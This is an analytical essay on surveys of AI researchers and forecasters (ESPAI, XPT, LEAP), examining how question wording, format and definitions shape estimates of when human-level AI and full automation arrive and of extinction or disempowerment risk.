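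The final two numbers are odd because the median for FAOL is lower than the median for the occupation respondents named. FAOL covers all occupations, so a consistent respondent would never give it an earlier date than the one they named. If everyone had answered both questions consistently, the median for FAOL couldn't have been lower. Some people must have contradicted themselves or skipped a question. Still, the numbers are close enough to suggest that many respondents more or less repeated their previous answer.

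It was reasonable to repeat the date for the last job when answering about FAOL, because someone who expects that job to take 100 years to automate should expect FAOL to take at least as long. If the order of the questions distorted anything, it was probably the date for the last job. Someone who has just said that AI researchers' work will be automated in 50 years, and must now name one of the last occupations to be automated, will tend to choose a harder one and then has to give it more than 50 years.

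Naming the last occupation makes respondents think about the hardest case, even if they aren't trying to be consistent. Both FAOL and HLMI depend entirely on that case, but the survey didn't ask the HLMI respondents to name the hardest task. This explanation fits the 2016 medians best. The median is 40 years for HLMI, 50 for the job of AI researcher, and 100 for a job respondents chose because it would be difficult to automate.

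The averaged curves give a less tidy picture. In the 2016 paper's regional breakdown, respondents who had been undergraduates in Europe gave even odds that AI researchers would be automated within 80 years, compared with 109 years for those from Asia and 124 for those from North America. For FAOL, the figures were 131, 104 and 169 years. On this measure, much of the delay already appeared in the forecasts for AI researchers, before anyone had named a last occupation. The Asian group even put the automation of all jobs five years before that of AI researchers, which is impossible, though with only 97 FAOL responses worldwide the regional figures are very imprecise.

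Picturing real jobs may bring obstacles to mind, whether or not respondents have to name the hardest job. A surgeon has to cope with unexpected bleeding, and an AI researcher has to decide which problem is worth working on. But truck driving and shop work are real jobs too, and respondents gave them early dates. Walsh's AI experts also considered dozens of real jobs first, yet their date was no later than the 2016 date for HLMI. However, they were only dating "most professions", so the hardest jobs could still need people at that date.

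### Which date is closer to what researchers believe?

If FAOL respondents gave later dates because they had thought about the hardest jobs, their answers arguably deserve more weight. Both definitions require machines to beat people at everything, but only the FAOL group had to consider what "everything" includes. But if they gave later dates because a series of questions led them to, the HLMI date is the better guide.

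The 2023 survey contains a third estimate. Respondents said how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area had covered 40% in 10 years, it would need another 15 years at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. But reaching human level in one area, such as speech recognition, requires much less than doing every task. Grace and colleagues point out that no particular share of areas has to reach human level before machines can do all tasks.

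News reports and academic papers rarely discuss any of this, because most leave out the FAOL date. Adamczewski found that the HLMI results received far more coverage than the FAOL results. He prefers to merge the two questions into one estimate, which gives 2073. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) acknowledged that her headline figure was biased because it excluded the FAOL answers. Readers who see only 2047 can't know that a slightly different question gave a date in the next century.

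### Asking for years or for probabilities

The format of the question also affected the forecasts in every wave. Respondents asked to give probabilities for fixed years forecast later dates than those asked to give years for fixed probabilities.

In 2016, respondents who were asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing gave a median of 40 years. Those asked for the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%, although the first group's answer implies 50%. The original paper's regression suggests that asking for the number of years rather than the probability made timelines about 29% shorter, after controlling for region, gender, seniority and citations. The effect was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04).

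For the next two waves, the team published separate dates from the averaged curves for people who gave years and people who gave probabilities. In 2022, according to Grace, HLMI was 29 years away for the first group and 46 for the second. In 2023 the figures were 17 and 34. The difference was 17 years both times, but because both forecasts had become shorter, the longer one went from about 1.6 times the shorter one to twice as long.

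Adamczewski's retail salesperson example shows how little the answers to the two question formats can overlap. In 2023, the median respondent asked how likely it was that machines could do the job by 2043 said 50%. Among those asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. A typical answer in one format can therefore be unusually cautious in the other.

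The effect also occurs among people who aren't AI researchers. The team had seen it in earlier tests on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and psychologists had documented it in other kinds of forecasting. Nobody has a good explanation. Respondents may treat the numbers in the question as hints. A question that mentions 50 years makes 50 years seem like a normal time to wait, and a question about a 90% chance implies that the event will become very likely at some point.

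This makes it risky to compare surveys that used different formats. Earlier surveys of human-level AI mostly asked respondents to give years, and the 2016 respondents who were asked the same way gave a median date of about 2057, compared with 2061 in the combined result.

The question format can't explain the gap between forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL), because the organisers asked some people in each group for years and others for probabilities. In 2023, people who gave years put FAOL 50 years after HLMI, and people who gave probabilities thought HLMI was 15 times as likely as FAOL within 20 years.

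### An experiment that would separate the explanations

In all three waves, the term, the instruction about disruption and the preceding questions changed together, so the results can't show how much each contributed to the gap.

To separate them, a survey would have to vary each one independently:

| What varies | One version | The other version |
|---|---|---|
| Term | every task | all occupations |
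| Instruction | assume no major disruption to science | no such instruction |
| Preceding questions | none | date four examples, then name and date one of the last to be automated |

That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. The examples for people who read "task" would describe the same work as the examples for people who read "occupation", with "performing surgery" in place of "surgeon". If the preceding questions cause the gap, people who answer them should give later dates than people who don't, whichever term they read. If the term causes it, the gap between tasks and occupations should remain even without examples.

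The sample would be large enough. In 2023, 2,488 people gave usable answers about HLMI or FAOL, enough for about 311 per version. Every comparison would use the whole sample, with about 1,244 people on each side.

A small addition to the survey could separate the effect of thinking about hard cases from the wish to give consistent dates. Some respondents would name one of the last occupations to be automated without dating it. If their FAOL dates were as late as those of respondents who did date it, thinking about the job would be enough to cause the delay. If their dates were earlier, dating the job must matter too. To test for confusion about adoption, the organisers could ask some people both when machines could do every job and when they will actually be doing them. People who can account for slow adoption in the second answer have less reason to let it affect the first.

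Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys all used the same combinations of wording, which makes their results easier to compare over time but leaves the cause of the gap unknown. In their paper on the 2023 survey, published in a journal in October 2025, Grace and colleagues still write that they do not know what causes it.

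## Do changes between survey waves show changed minds or changed meanings?

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the year by which AI researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047. In the previous six years, it had moved by only one year. AI Impacts argues that it can accurately report changes over time because its questions have stayed almost identical. Identical wording rules out changes to the questions as an explanation for the 13-year drop, but the later survey may have reached different people, and respondents may have interpreted the same words differently.

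### What changed between 2022 and 2023

The definition of HLMI and 32 of the questions about narrow tasks were the same in both waves, but the sample was different. In 2022 the team invited a random half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it invited everyone it could contact from those two and four other venues, which cover a wider range of AI specialties. Between the waves, OpenAI released ChatGPT, two widely signed open letters warned about advanced AI, and governments began to discuss regulation.

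Grace and colleagues checked whether the new venues mattered by comparing the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two (58% of the sample) with the rest. The two groups' dates differed by about three months for HLMI and about six years for FAOL, whereas the FAOL date had dropped by 48 years between waves. The wider pool therefore explains little of the change.

The team also changed how it handled answers of "never". In 2022 it replaced them with the latest year any other respondent had given, and in 2023 with 100 million years. If this change had any effect, it would have made the 2023 dates later.

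Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, excluding the most extreme answers, the average predicted wait for a 50% chance of HLMI fell by 12.5 years between waves (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4 years).

That leaves the news about AI as the obvious cause, and the forecasts for narrow tasks partly support this. The expected wait became significantly shorter for seven of the 32 tasks, five of which involved language. Respondents expected an AI to write a bestselling novel about six years sooner than before, and to give good answers to questions without a settled answer five years sooner. Their forecasts for StarCraft, Atari games and LEGO hardly changed. Researchers who had just seen ChatGPT might well have changed their forecasts in this way.

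On average, though, forecasts for the 32 tasks moved only one year earlier, compared with 13 years for HLMI. This is partly because respondents already expected most of the tasks within about ten years, so those forecasts could not have moved 13 years earlier. Forecasts for harder work had more room to move. The expected wait for machines that could replace AI researchers shortened by about 22 years, while the expected wait for automated truck drivers stayed the same.

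The standstill between 2016 and 2022 appears only if one compares predicted dates rather than years remaining. Grace described the HLMI timeline as about eight years shorter in 2022, because the wait fell from 45 years to 37. But six of those years had passed between the surveys, so the predicted date moved only about two years earlier. A respondent who answers "40 years" in every wave gives a later date each time, and one who answers "2060" gives a shorter wait, so either could be described as having changed their forecast or kept it.

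### A new definition in 2019

The survey by Zhang and colleagues fell between the first two ESPAI waves, so it could have shown whether researchers' views were as stable as those waves suggest. But it gave new respondents the looser definition of HLMI. They still predicted almost the same date for HLMI as the 2016 respondents, and Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign of stable views.

The same team also wrote to all 352 people who had answered in 2016, and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. These people saw the old definition again. Their forecast moved from 2062 to 2076, so the predicted wait grew from 46 years to 57 even though three years had passed.

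If the 49 panel members were typical, researchers had become more pessimistic, and the looser definition hid the change by making the new respondents' date earlier. If they weren't typical, or if their change was due to chance, which Zhang and colleagues' tests could not rule out, views may have been stable and the new definition may have made little difference. The panel makes it more plausible that growing pessimism and a looser definition cancelled out, but 49 people are too few to establish this.

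The survey could have avoided the problem by randomly assigning new respondents to the old or new definition, half to each. Answers under the old definition would have extended the 2016 series, and the difference between the two groups would have measured the effect of the new wording. Instead, the survey gave all new respondents the new definition and returning respondents the old one. AI Impacts notes that the 2019 survey reworded or altered many questions, and Grace and colleagues leave that survey out of their table comparing the waves.

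The HLMI forecast can also stay steady while other forecasts change a lot. Zhang and colleagues' respondents expected an AI to write a bestselling novel by 2034, whereas the 2016 respondents expected this by 2059. The researchers had evidently changed their minds about something that did not show up in their HLMI forecast.

### How a reading can drift

Even if a survey never changes its wording, respondents may read it differently as AI improves. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner compares AGI to a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When people began using the term in the early 2000s, they mainly wanted to contrast it with narrow systems, which were so far from the cloud that its exact shape didn't matter. As AI gets closer to the cloud, the ideas in it become easier to tell apart, and people have to decide which of them they mean.

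Current systems make this decision harder because their abilities are uneven. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, describes AI as superhuman in some ways and subhuman in others. One definition he considers requires that employers would prefer an AI to a person for almost any job, and he thinks this is clearly not yet true. He also describes people who reply that the raw intelligence already exists and only needs the right software around it. Ten years ago, these two groups could have given the same survey answer without noticing that they meant different things.

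Respondents could come to interpret "AGI" more strictly or more loosely between survey waves. When AI masters something that seemed to need general intelligence, such as holding a conversation, they may notice what it still lacks and adopt a stricter standard. They may also get used to hearing company leaders call their products AGI and accept a looser one.

Suppose everyone in a survey expects, as Ana and Ben did, that AI will do all desk work by 2032 and all work by 2045. In the first wave, 60% take "AGI" to mean all desk work and the rest take it to mean all work, so the median answer is 2032. By the second wave, robots have been in the news and only 45% still take it to mean desk work, so the median is 2045. A newspaper could report that experts have pushed AGI back by 13 years, although nobody's expectations about AI have changed.

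Drift in meaning can also reverse a real trend. Suppose that by the second wave every respondent has moved their forecasts earlier, and now expects AI to do desk work by 2029 and all work by 2040. If the share who read "AGI" as desk work still falls to 45%, the median forecast for AGI moves later, from 2032 to 2040.

| | Desk work by | All work by | Share reading "AGI" as desk work | Median answer |
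|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 2032 | 2045 | 60% | 2032 |
| Second wave, same beliefs | 2032 | 2045 | 45% | 2045 |
| Second wave, more optimistic | 2029 | 2040 | 45% | 2040 |

The median exaggerates the effect, as it did with Ana and Ben. If beliefs stayed the same, the mean would move only from about 2037 to 2039. That two-year shift is still larger than the change in the HLMI date between 2016 and 2022.

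### Did the reading of HLMI drift?

Respondents are less likely to change how they understand a term between waves if the survey defines it than if it only says "AGI". But many respondents seem to answer from a general idea of human-level AI rather than the definition, and ChatGPT may have changed that idea. Someone who pictured a robot in 2022 might have pictured a very good chatbot in 2023 and given an earlier date for that reason alone.

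The FAOL question offers a rough check because it used different words and went to different people. Between 2022 and 2023, the wait for HLMI fell from 37 years to 24 and the wait for FAOL fell from 142 to 93, both drops of about 35%. A looser reading of "every task" would not by itself explain why the forecast about occupations shrank in proportion. The check is far from conclusive, because a looser idea of human-level AI could have affected both questions. The two forecasts also moved in opposite directions between 2016 and 2022, when the wait for FAOL grew by 20 years, so the match may be partly coincidence.

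Questions about what would happen after HLMI offer another check. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions by then. These medians were the same in 2016 and 2023. If respondents had started to picture a weaker machine, they should have expected less from its first two years. A small change might not show up in such round numbers, and respondents could have pictured a weaker machine but also expected more from any given machine. But there is no sign of the large change in meaning needed to explain a 13-year drop.

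Most of the drop therefore probably came from researchers changing their minds. They had good reason to, and have had more since. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little.

### Asking the same people again

ESPAI invites a new set of recent authors for each wave, so its sample changes even when the list of venues doesn't. Asking the same panel the same question twice removes this source of change. It also cancels out stable differences in how respondents interpret the question, because a respondent's strict standard doesn't affect the trend if they apply it both times.

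In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, LEAP asked its panelists how much AI would affect society by 2040. They divided their probabilities among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("of the century"), agriculture at level 9 ("of the millennium") and the rise of humans at level 10 ("of the epoch").

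The Forecasting Research Institute could match 264 experts and superforecasters across the two waves, and reports the average level each group expected, along with figures for the public:

| Group | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to every expert moving 20 percentage points of probability up one level. Views on which level was most likely changed more visibly. The share of matched experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice shifted from "technology of the decade" (38%) to "technology of the century" (43%).

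About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% went up by more than that, and 11% went down by more. Moving more than one level is a big change, roughly from credit cards to electricity, and it seems odd that 11% would become that much less impressed by AI in those particular nine months. Some may have had good reasons, but others were probably imprecise or read the scale differently the second time.

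The scale allows different readings. Electricity took decades to transform factories and homes, so a panelist who compares AI's effects by 2040 with everything electricity has ever done will choose a lower level than one who compares them with electricity's first few decades. The labels and the examples can also imply different levels, since AI could be the most important technology of this century and still matter less than electricity did.

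These differences affect measured change only if people switch readings between waves. That seems less likely here than with "human-level AI", because each new model can alter people's idea of human-level AI but not the history of electricity. Panelists could still forget how they had read the question nine months earlier. Repeating it after a week or two, before much could happen in AI, would show how much answers shift for other reasons.

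When forecasters publish their reasoning, readers can see why an individual's forecast changed. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In three months, Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. One reason was faster progress in the length of software tasks AI can complete, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures by how long the tasks take humans. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the doubling time for this length from 5.5 months to 4.

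He also lowered the length of task that he thought AI would have to complete, with 80% reliability, from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, since 2^1.6 ≈ 3. At four months per doubling, this shortens the forecast by a little over six months, roughly a third of the total change. The written milestone stayed the same, so this counts as a new belief about what it takes to replace engineers. If the milestone had just been "AGI", it would have been hard to tell whether he had changed his belief or his definition.

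By November 2026 the group was forecasting a different milestone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The earlier headline date of mid 2028 was for another milestone, so the 2027 date should be compared instead with Kokotajlo's August forecast, in which he gave the superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically.

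### The 2024 wave

AI Impacts has published the results of the 2024 ESPAI as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle is "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", so forecasts presumably moved earlier again. AI Impacts' website calls it the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the 2023 wave had 2,778 respondents. Because the 2024 sample was little more than half that size, it is worth checking again whether the same kinds of researchers answered. They also answered before the 18 months of progress that Todd scored, so the results probably no longer reflect what researchers expect.

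## What are experts estimating when they give a probability of "extinction"?

Researchers' forecasts of disaster have changed much less between survey waves than their forecasts of when HLMI will arrive. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median ESPAI respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would turn out about as badly as human extinction. Headline writers shortened this to a 5% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, but respondents were never asked how likely it is that everyone dies.

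### Four wordings

Nearly everyone who takes the survey answers a question about HLMI's long-run effect on humanity. They must assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

Since 2022, respondents have also answered one randomly assigned version of a second question. Every version asks for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In one version the cause is "future AI advances", and in another it is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". A version added in 2023 also gives AI advances as the cause but counts only the next 100 years.

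| Wording | Median, 2016 | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI | 5% | 5% | 5% | 14% | 9% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | – | 5% | 5% | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| The same from inability to control AI | – | 10% | 10% | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| The same from AI advances, within 100 years | – | – | 5% | – | 14.4% |

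"Extremely bad" is the loosest of these phrases, because extinction is only an example. A respondent could also count a war that kills a billion people, or a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power for centuries. The second question is stricter, but people can still disagree about what it covers. Suppose that in 2150 AI systems run every government and company, and people live long, comfortable lives but can't change this arrangement. One respondent might call that permanent and severe disempowerment, while another might consider it a good outcome.

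The team chose the broader wording to include futures that amount to the end of humanity even if some people survive. Philosophers who study these risks have similar reasons for looking beyond extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves compares possible definitions and finds that human extinction is a useful concept but doesn't cover all the cases of interest. In a survey, however, the broader wording combines several outcomes into one number. Someone who answers 10% might put extinction at 1% and disempowerment at 9%, or the reverse.

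Grace concedes in AI Impacts' FAQ that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the total. Some respondents wrote in other dangers, and in her experience AI researchers often worry more about things other than extinction. She also suspects that the two halves of the phrase bring different causes to mind. None of the survey's questions separates the two, so readers can't tell from the results how much of the 5% is extinction.

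The first two rows of the table are also hard to reconcile. If only HLMI could cause the disaster, then

P(disaster) = P(HLMI) × P(disaster, given HLMI),

so the probability that assumes HLMI should be at least as high as the one that doesn't. "Extremely bad" also seems to include more than extinction and disempowerment, which should raise it further. Yet the mean in 2023 was 9% for the question that assumes HLMI and 16.2% for the one about AI advances. Perhaps some respondents thought that AI well short of HLMI could bring about the disaster, or that disempowerment wouldn't be extremely bad. The format may matter more. People who have to divide 100% among several outcomes must take every point they give to disaster from something else, whereas a question about a single outcome has no such limit.

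Grace and colleagues note that the medians are close, and suggest that most of the "extremely bad" answers therefore refer to extinction or something equally severe. Close medians are weak evidence for this when so many people answer in round numbers. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, but the median stayed at 5%. Two questions could likewise have close medians even if their answers differed greatly.

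### Why did the narrower question get a higher answer?

Failing to control AI is one way AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment. Others include a war fought with AI weapons, or a terrorist group using AI to design a virus. The probability of extinction or disempowerment from failed control therefore can't be higher than the probability from AI advances in general, but in both waves the median was 10% for failed control and 5% for AI advances in general. No individual contradicted themselves, because each respondent saw only one version of the question.

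Chance could reasonably explain the 2022 result, when only 162 people answered the question about control and 149 the one about AI advances. Based on the published means and standard deviations, a gap at least that large would turn up about one time in twelve even if the wording made no difference. In 2023, with 661 and 1,321 answers, it would turn up less than one time in a hundred, so the wording probably does have an effect.

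The gap between the versions is also smaller than the medians suggest. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents answered 10% or more, depending on the version. The 51% must belong to the question about control, since only that question had a median as high as 10%. If two in every hundred of its respondents had answered 5% instead, the median would have dropped below 10%, probably to 5%. The means, which don't jump between round numbers, were about 1.3 times as high for failed control in 2022 and 1.2 times as high in 2023.

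That still leaves the more specific question with the higher estimate. The best-known explanation is that a specific story is easier to imagine than a general category. "Future AI advances" leaves respondents to think of their own route to disaster, and a busy researcher may not think of one. The more specific version supplies one. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for judging a detailed scenario more likely than a vaguer one that includes it.

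The wording of the question may also have misled respondents. They were asked for the probability of human inability to control AI "causing" extinction or disempowerment, which a hurried reader could take to mean "if humans can't control AI, how likely is it that this ends in disaster?" Suppose a respondent sees a 30% chance that humans fail to control AI, and a one-in-three chance that such a failure ends in disaster. Their answer should be 10%, but on the mistaken reading it would be 33%. A small minority reading the question this way would be enough to produce the gap. Respondents may also differ over what counts as losing control.

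The 100-year limit should have lowered the answers, but the mean was only slightly lower with the limit (14.4%) than without it (16.2%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Either respondents expect most of the danger to come within a century, which would fit a date of 2047 for HLMI, or many of them paid little attention to the limit. Grace concludes more cautiously from the version with the limit that the median for the risk over all time is at least 5%. The median for the century was 5%, the team assigned the versions at random, and the risk over all time can't be lower than the risk over 100 years.

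### Counting deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids the problem of defining disempowerment by using numbers of deaths and survivors. In the XPT, an AI catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humanity (around 800 million people) within five years. Extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left alive.

These thresholds are far apart. A disaster that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave eight million survivors, so it would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction. To leave fewer than 5,000 survivors, a disaster would have to kill about 99.99994% of the population, including people on remote islands, in submarines and at polar research stations. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Morris (2023), *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, guessed that many forecasters had pictured losses of 99% to 99.99% when they answered the extinction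 question, and suggested that the organisers ask about several intermediate thresholds.

LEAP used the 10% threshold again in its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Its panelists estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in two scenarios: a slow one, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The table gives the median answers from both projects.

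| Group and event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT AI experts: extinction from AI | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| XPT AI experts: catastrophe from AI | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| XPT superforecasters: extinction from AI | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| XPT superforecasters: catastrophe from AI | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| LEAP experts: catastrophe, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts: catastrophe, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

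Quoting the 10% in the last row as experts' estimate of extinction risk would be wrong, because a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity and leave more than seven billion people alive. There is also no fixed factor for converting catastrophe risk to extinction risk. The XPT's AI experts thought catastrophe four times as likely as extinction by 2100, but more than 17 times as likely by 2030. Superforecasters thought it 100 times as likely by 2030.

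The 10% also applies only if AI progress is rapid. A panelist's overall estimate would be the average of their answers for each scenario, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is. If the risk in a moderate scenario lies between the other two, a panelist with the median views would have an overall estimate between 2% and 10% by 2100.

Even the slow scenario is open to interpretation. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (Bouchard, 2025) quotes LEAP's 2025 text, in which AI under "slow progress" can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. Bouchard thought this far too ambitious for a slowest case, but Connacher Murphy, a LEAP co-author, replied that some people believed AI had already reached this level. To answer, those people have to imagine a strange and perhaps unusually safe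 world in which AI hardly improves for years.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that rapid progress raises the risk about fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. The panel also estimated a 15% risk of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 under rapid progress. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one. Some panelists argued that AI was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that they could hardly picture a catastrophe without it. Others treated nuclear war or a pandemic as a separate danger. The two groups may have been classifying the same event differently, since a war that begins with a faulty AI warning system could be counted under either AI or nuclear war.

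Headline figures from the XPT can create a similar confusion because they cover extinction from every cause, including nuclear war and engineered diseases. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%.

An ESPAI answer doesn't fit anywhere on this scale of deaths, because it can include futures in which nobody dies. Here is how the definitions would classify four outcomes, if each happened because of AI and before 2100:

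| Outcome | ESPAI: extinction or disempowerment | XPT: extinction | XPT and LEAP: catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies within a year | yes | yes | yes |
| 99.9% die within a year, and the survivors rebuild | depends on the respondent | no | yes |
| One billion die within five years, and the rest recover | no | no | yes |
| Nobody dies, but humans permanently lose all say over the future | yes | no | no |

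Experts gave three of these events a median probability of 5%. ESPAI respondents gave it to extinction or disempowerment with no deadline, the XPT's AI experts to a catastrophe by 2050, and LEAP's experts to a catastrophe by 2050 if progress is rapid. The last two estimates can be compared because they use the same threshold and deadline. LEAP's estimate for rapid progress, the most dangerous scenario, was about the same as the XPT's estimate for all scenarios together, and for a catastrophe by 2100 it was lower. The choice of experts may be the reason. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity.

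### Percentages and odds

Ezra Karger and colleagues found the almost millionfold difference in a study of the public, published in 2023 with the XPT's results. They surveyed 912 college graduates, who answered in percentages. The median answer was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first read examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike. They then filled in the X in a "1-in-X" chance that humanity would go extinct. Bouchard gives the median as 1 in 15 million, and

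0.05 ÷ (1 / 15,000,000) = 750,000,

so the estimate was 750,000 times lower than before. The median respondent now thought the end of humanity fifty times less likely than one person's death by lightning.

Two things changed between the surveys, and either could have caused the drop. The examples may have pulled answers down, since someone who has just read the odds of being struck by lightning will probably think in hundreds of thousands. Or the format alone may have lowered them. People mostly see percentages in elections and weather forecasts, where the numbers run from about 5 to 95, but see "1 in X" in settings such as lotteries. In the comments on the announcement, readers disagreed about which change mattered more. One proposed keeping the format but starting the examples from a coin toss (1 in 2) and a die roll (1 in 6), which would remove the pull towards tiny numbers. Testing both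 formats with both kinds of examples would show how much each change contributed.

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) advises against comparing risks in the form "1 in X" because people can mistake a bigger denominator for a bigger risk, and so think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. Some of the graduates could have made the same mistake when answering and typed a large number to express a large danger. But percentages are awkward for very small risks, since a respondent has to type 0.0000067 to enter 1 in 15 million as a percentage.

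If AI researchers are as easily swayed as the graduates, the ESPAI's 5% could reflect a belief close to zero. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace gives several reasons to doubt this. Someone who believes the risk is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, and it's hard to see how they would arrive at 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which can't plausibly be attempts to express a tiny number. If the low figures were people's considered views, researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines should give lower estimates than those who haven't, but their estimates are similar or slightly higher. She adds that the effect has appeared only once, as far as she knows, and that nobody has shown that the lower answers are more accurate.

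Her first argument addresses rounding, which isn't the main worry. The median graduate also answered 5% when asked for a percentage, and a sample of the same people then gave 1 in 15 million. Whatever the reason, people can evidently move between these two answers. The argument from further thought is also open to doubt, because researchers who find the danger plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

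Her point about the higher answers is stronger. If everyone who said 5% or less to the question about AI advances really meant zero, the median would fall to zero. But at most 59% of respondents gave such answers, so the mean would fall by no more than 0.59 × 5, or about 3 percentage points, from 16% to 13%. For the mean to be close to zero, the people who said 20% or 50% would also have to be wrong about their own beliefs.

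Experienced forecasters also seem willing to use fractions of a percent. Superforecasters in the XPT answered in percentages and still gave a median of 0.0001% for extinction from AI by 2030. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion barely changed the views of either the experts or the superforecasters, which suggests that their views were firmer than the graduates'. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected the format to matter less for both groups, because the experts had already formed opinions and the superforecasters were used to probabilities. But another commenter pointed out that an effect a thousand times smaller than the one in the public survey could still change an estimate several hundredfold.

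AI researchers are probably somewhere in between. They are more comfortable with numbers than most graduates, but few have practised forecasting rare events, and the ESPAI gives them no examples for comparison. Morris explains that such events are hard to study because asking about them changes the answer. People tend to treat a tiny probability as zero until somebody asks about it, and then give it too much weight. The institute was testing new ways of asking about such risks, and was considering giving forecasters a known risk, such as a lightning strike, and asking whether the risk of interest is higher or lower.

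In his reply to Bouchard, Murphy treats the experiment as evidence that surveys measure very low probabilities badly, rather than that wording matters much in general. It gives little reason to distrust higher estimates such as LEAP's 62% for a major AI-driven harm event by 2050. Whether it gives reason to distrust the ESPAI's 5% depends on whether researchers privately think the risk is tiny, which is what the survey is meant to measure.

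### Does the survey exaggerate the risk?

Some AI researchers object to the survey questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, who read the 2023 questions and declined to take part. He thought they were framed from the standpoint of people who already fear extinction, and he disliked having to assume that HLMI will be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without naming a mechanism.

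Dietterich's complaint about HLMI applies to the "extremely bad" question but not to the other three, which don't assume HLMI and had higher mean answers. Van Erven is right that the questions are vague, which makes the answers hard to interpret but not necessarily too high. The one version that names a mechanism, failed control, got the highest answers, so a survey with more detailed scenarios might well have produced more alarming headlines.

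A separate objection concerns who takes part. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the team left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, and suspected that junior researchers and people eager to be heard were more likely to reply. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruist organisations. Grace has evidence against much of this. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey, so few can have left in protest at the questions on extinction. Among respondents who had thought little or very little about smarter-than-human machines, the median for extinction or disempowerment was also 5%. This makes it unlikely that worried volunteers produced the result, though the views of the 85% who never replied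 are unknown.

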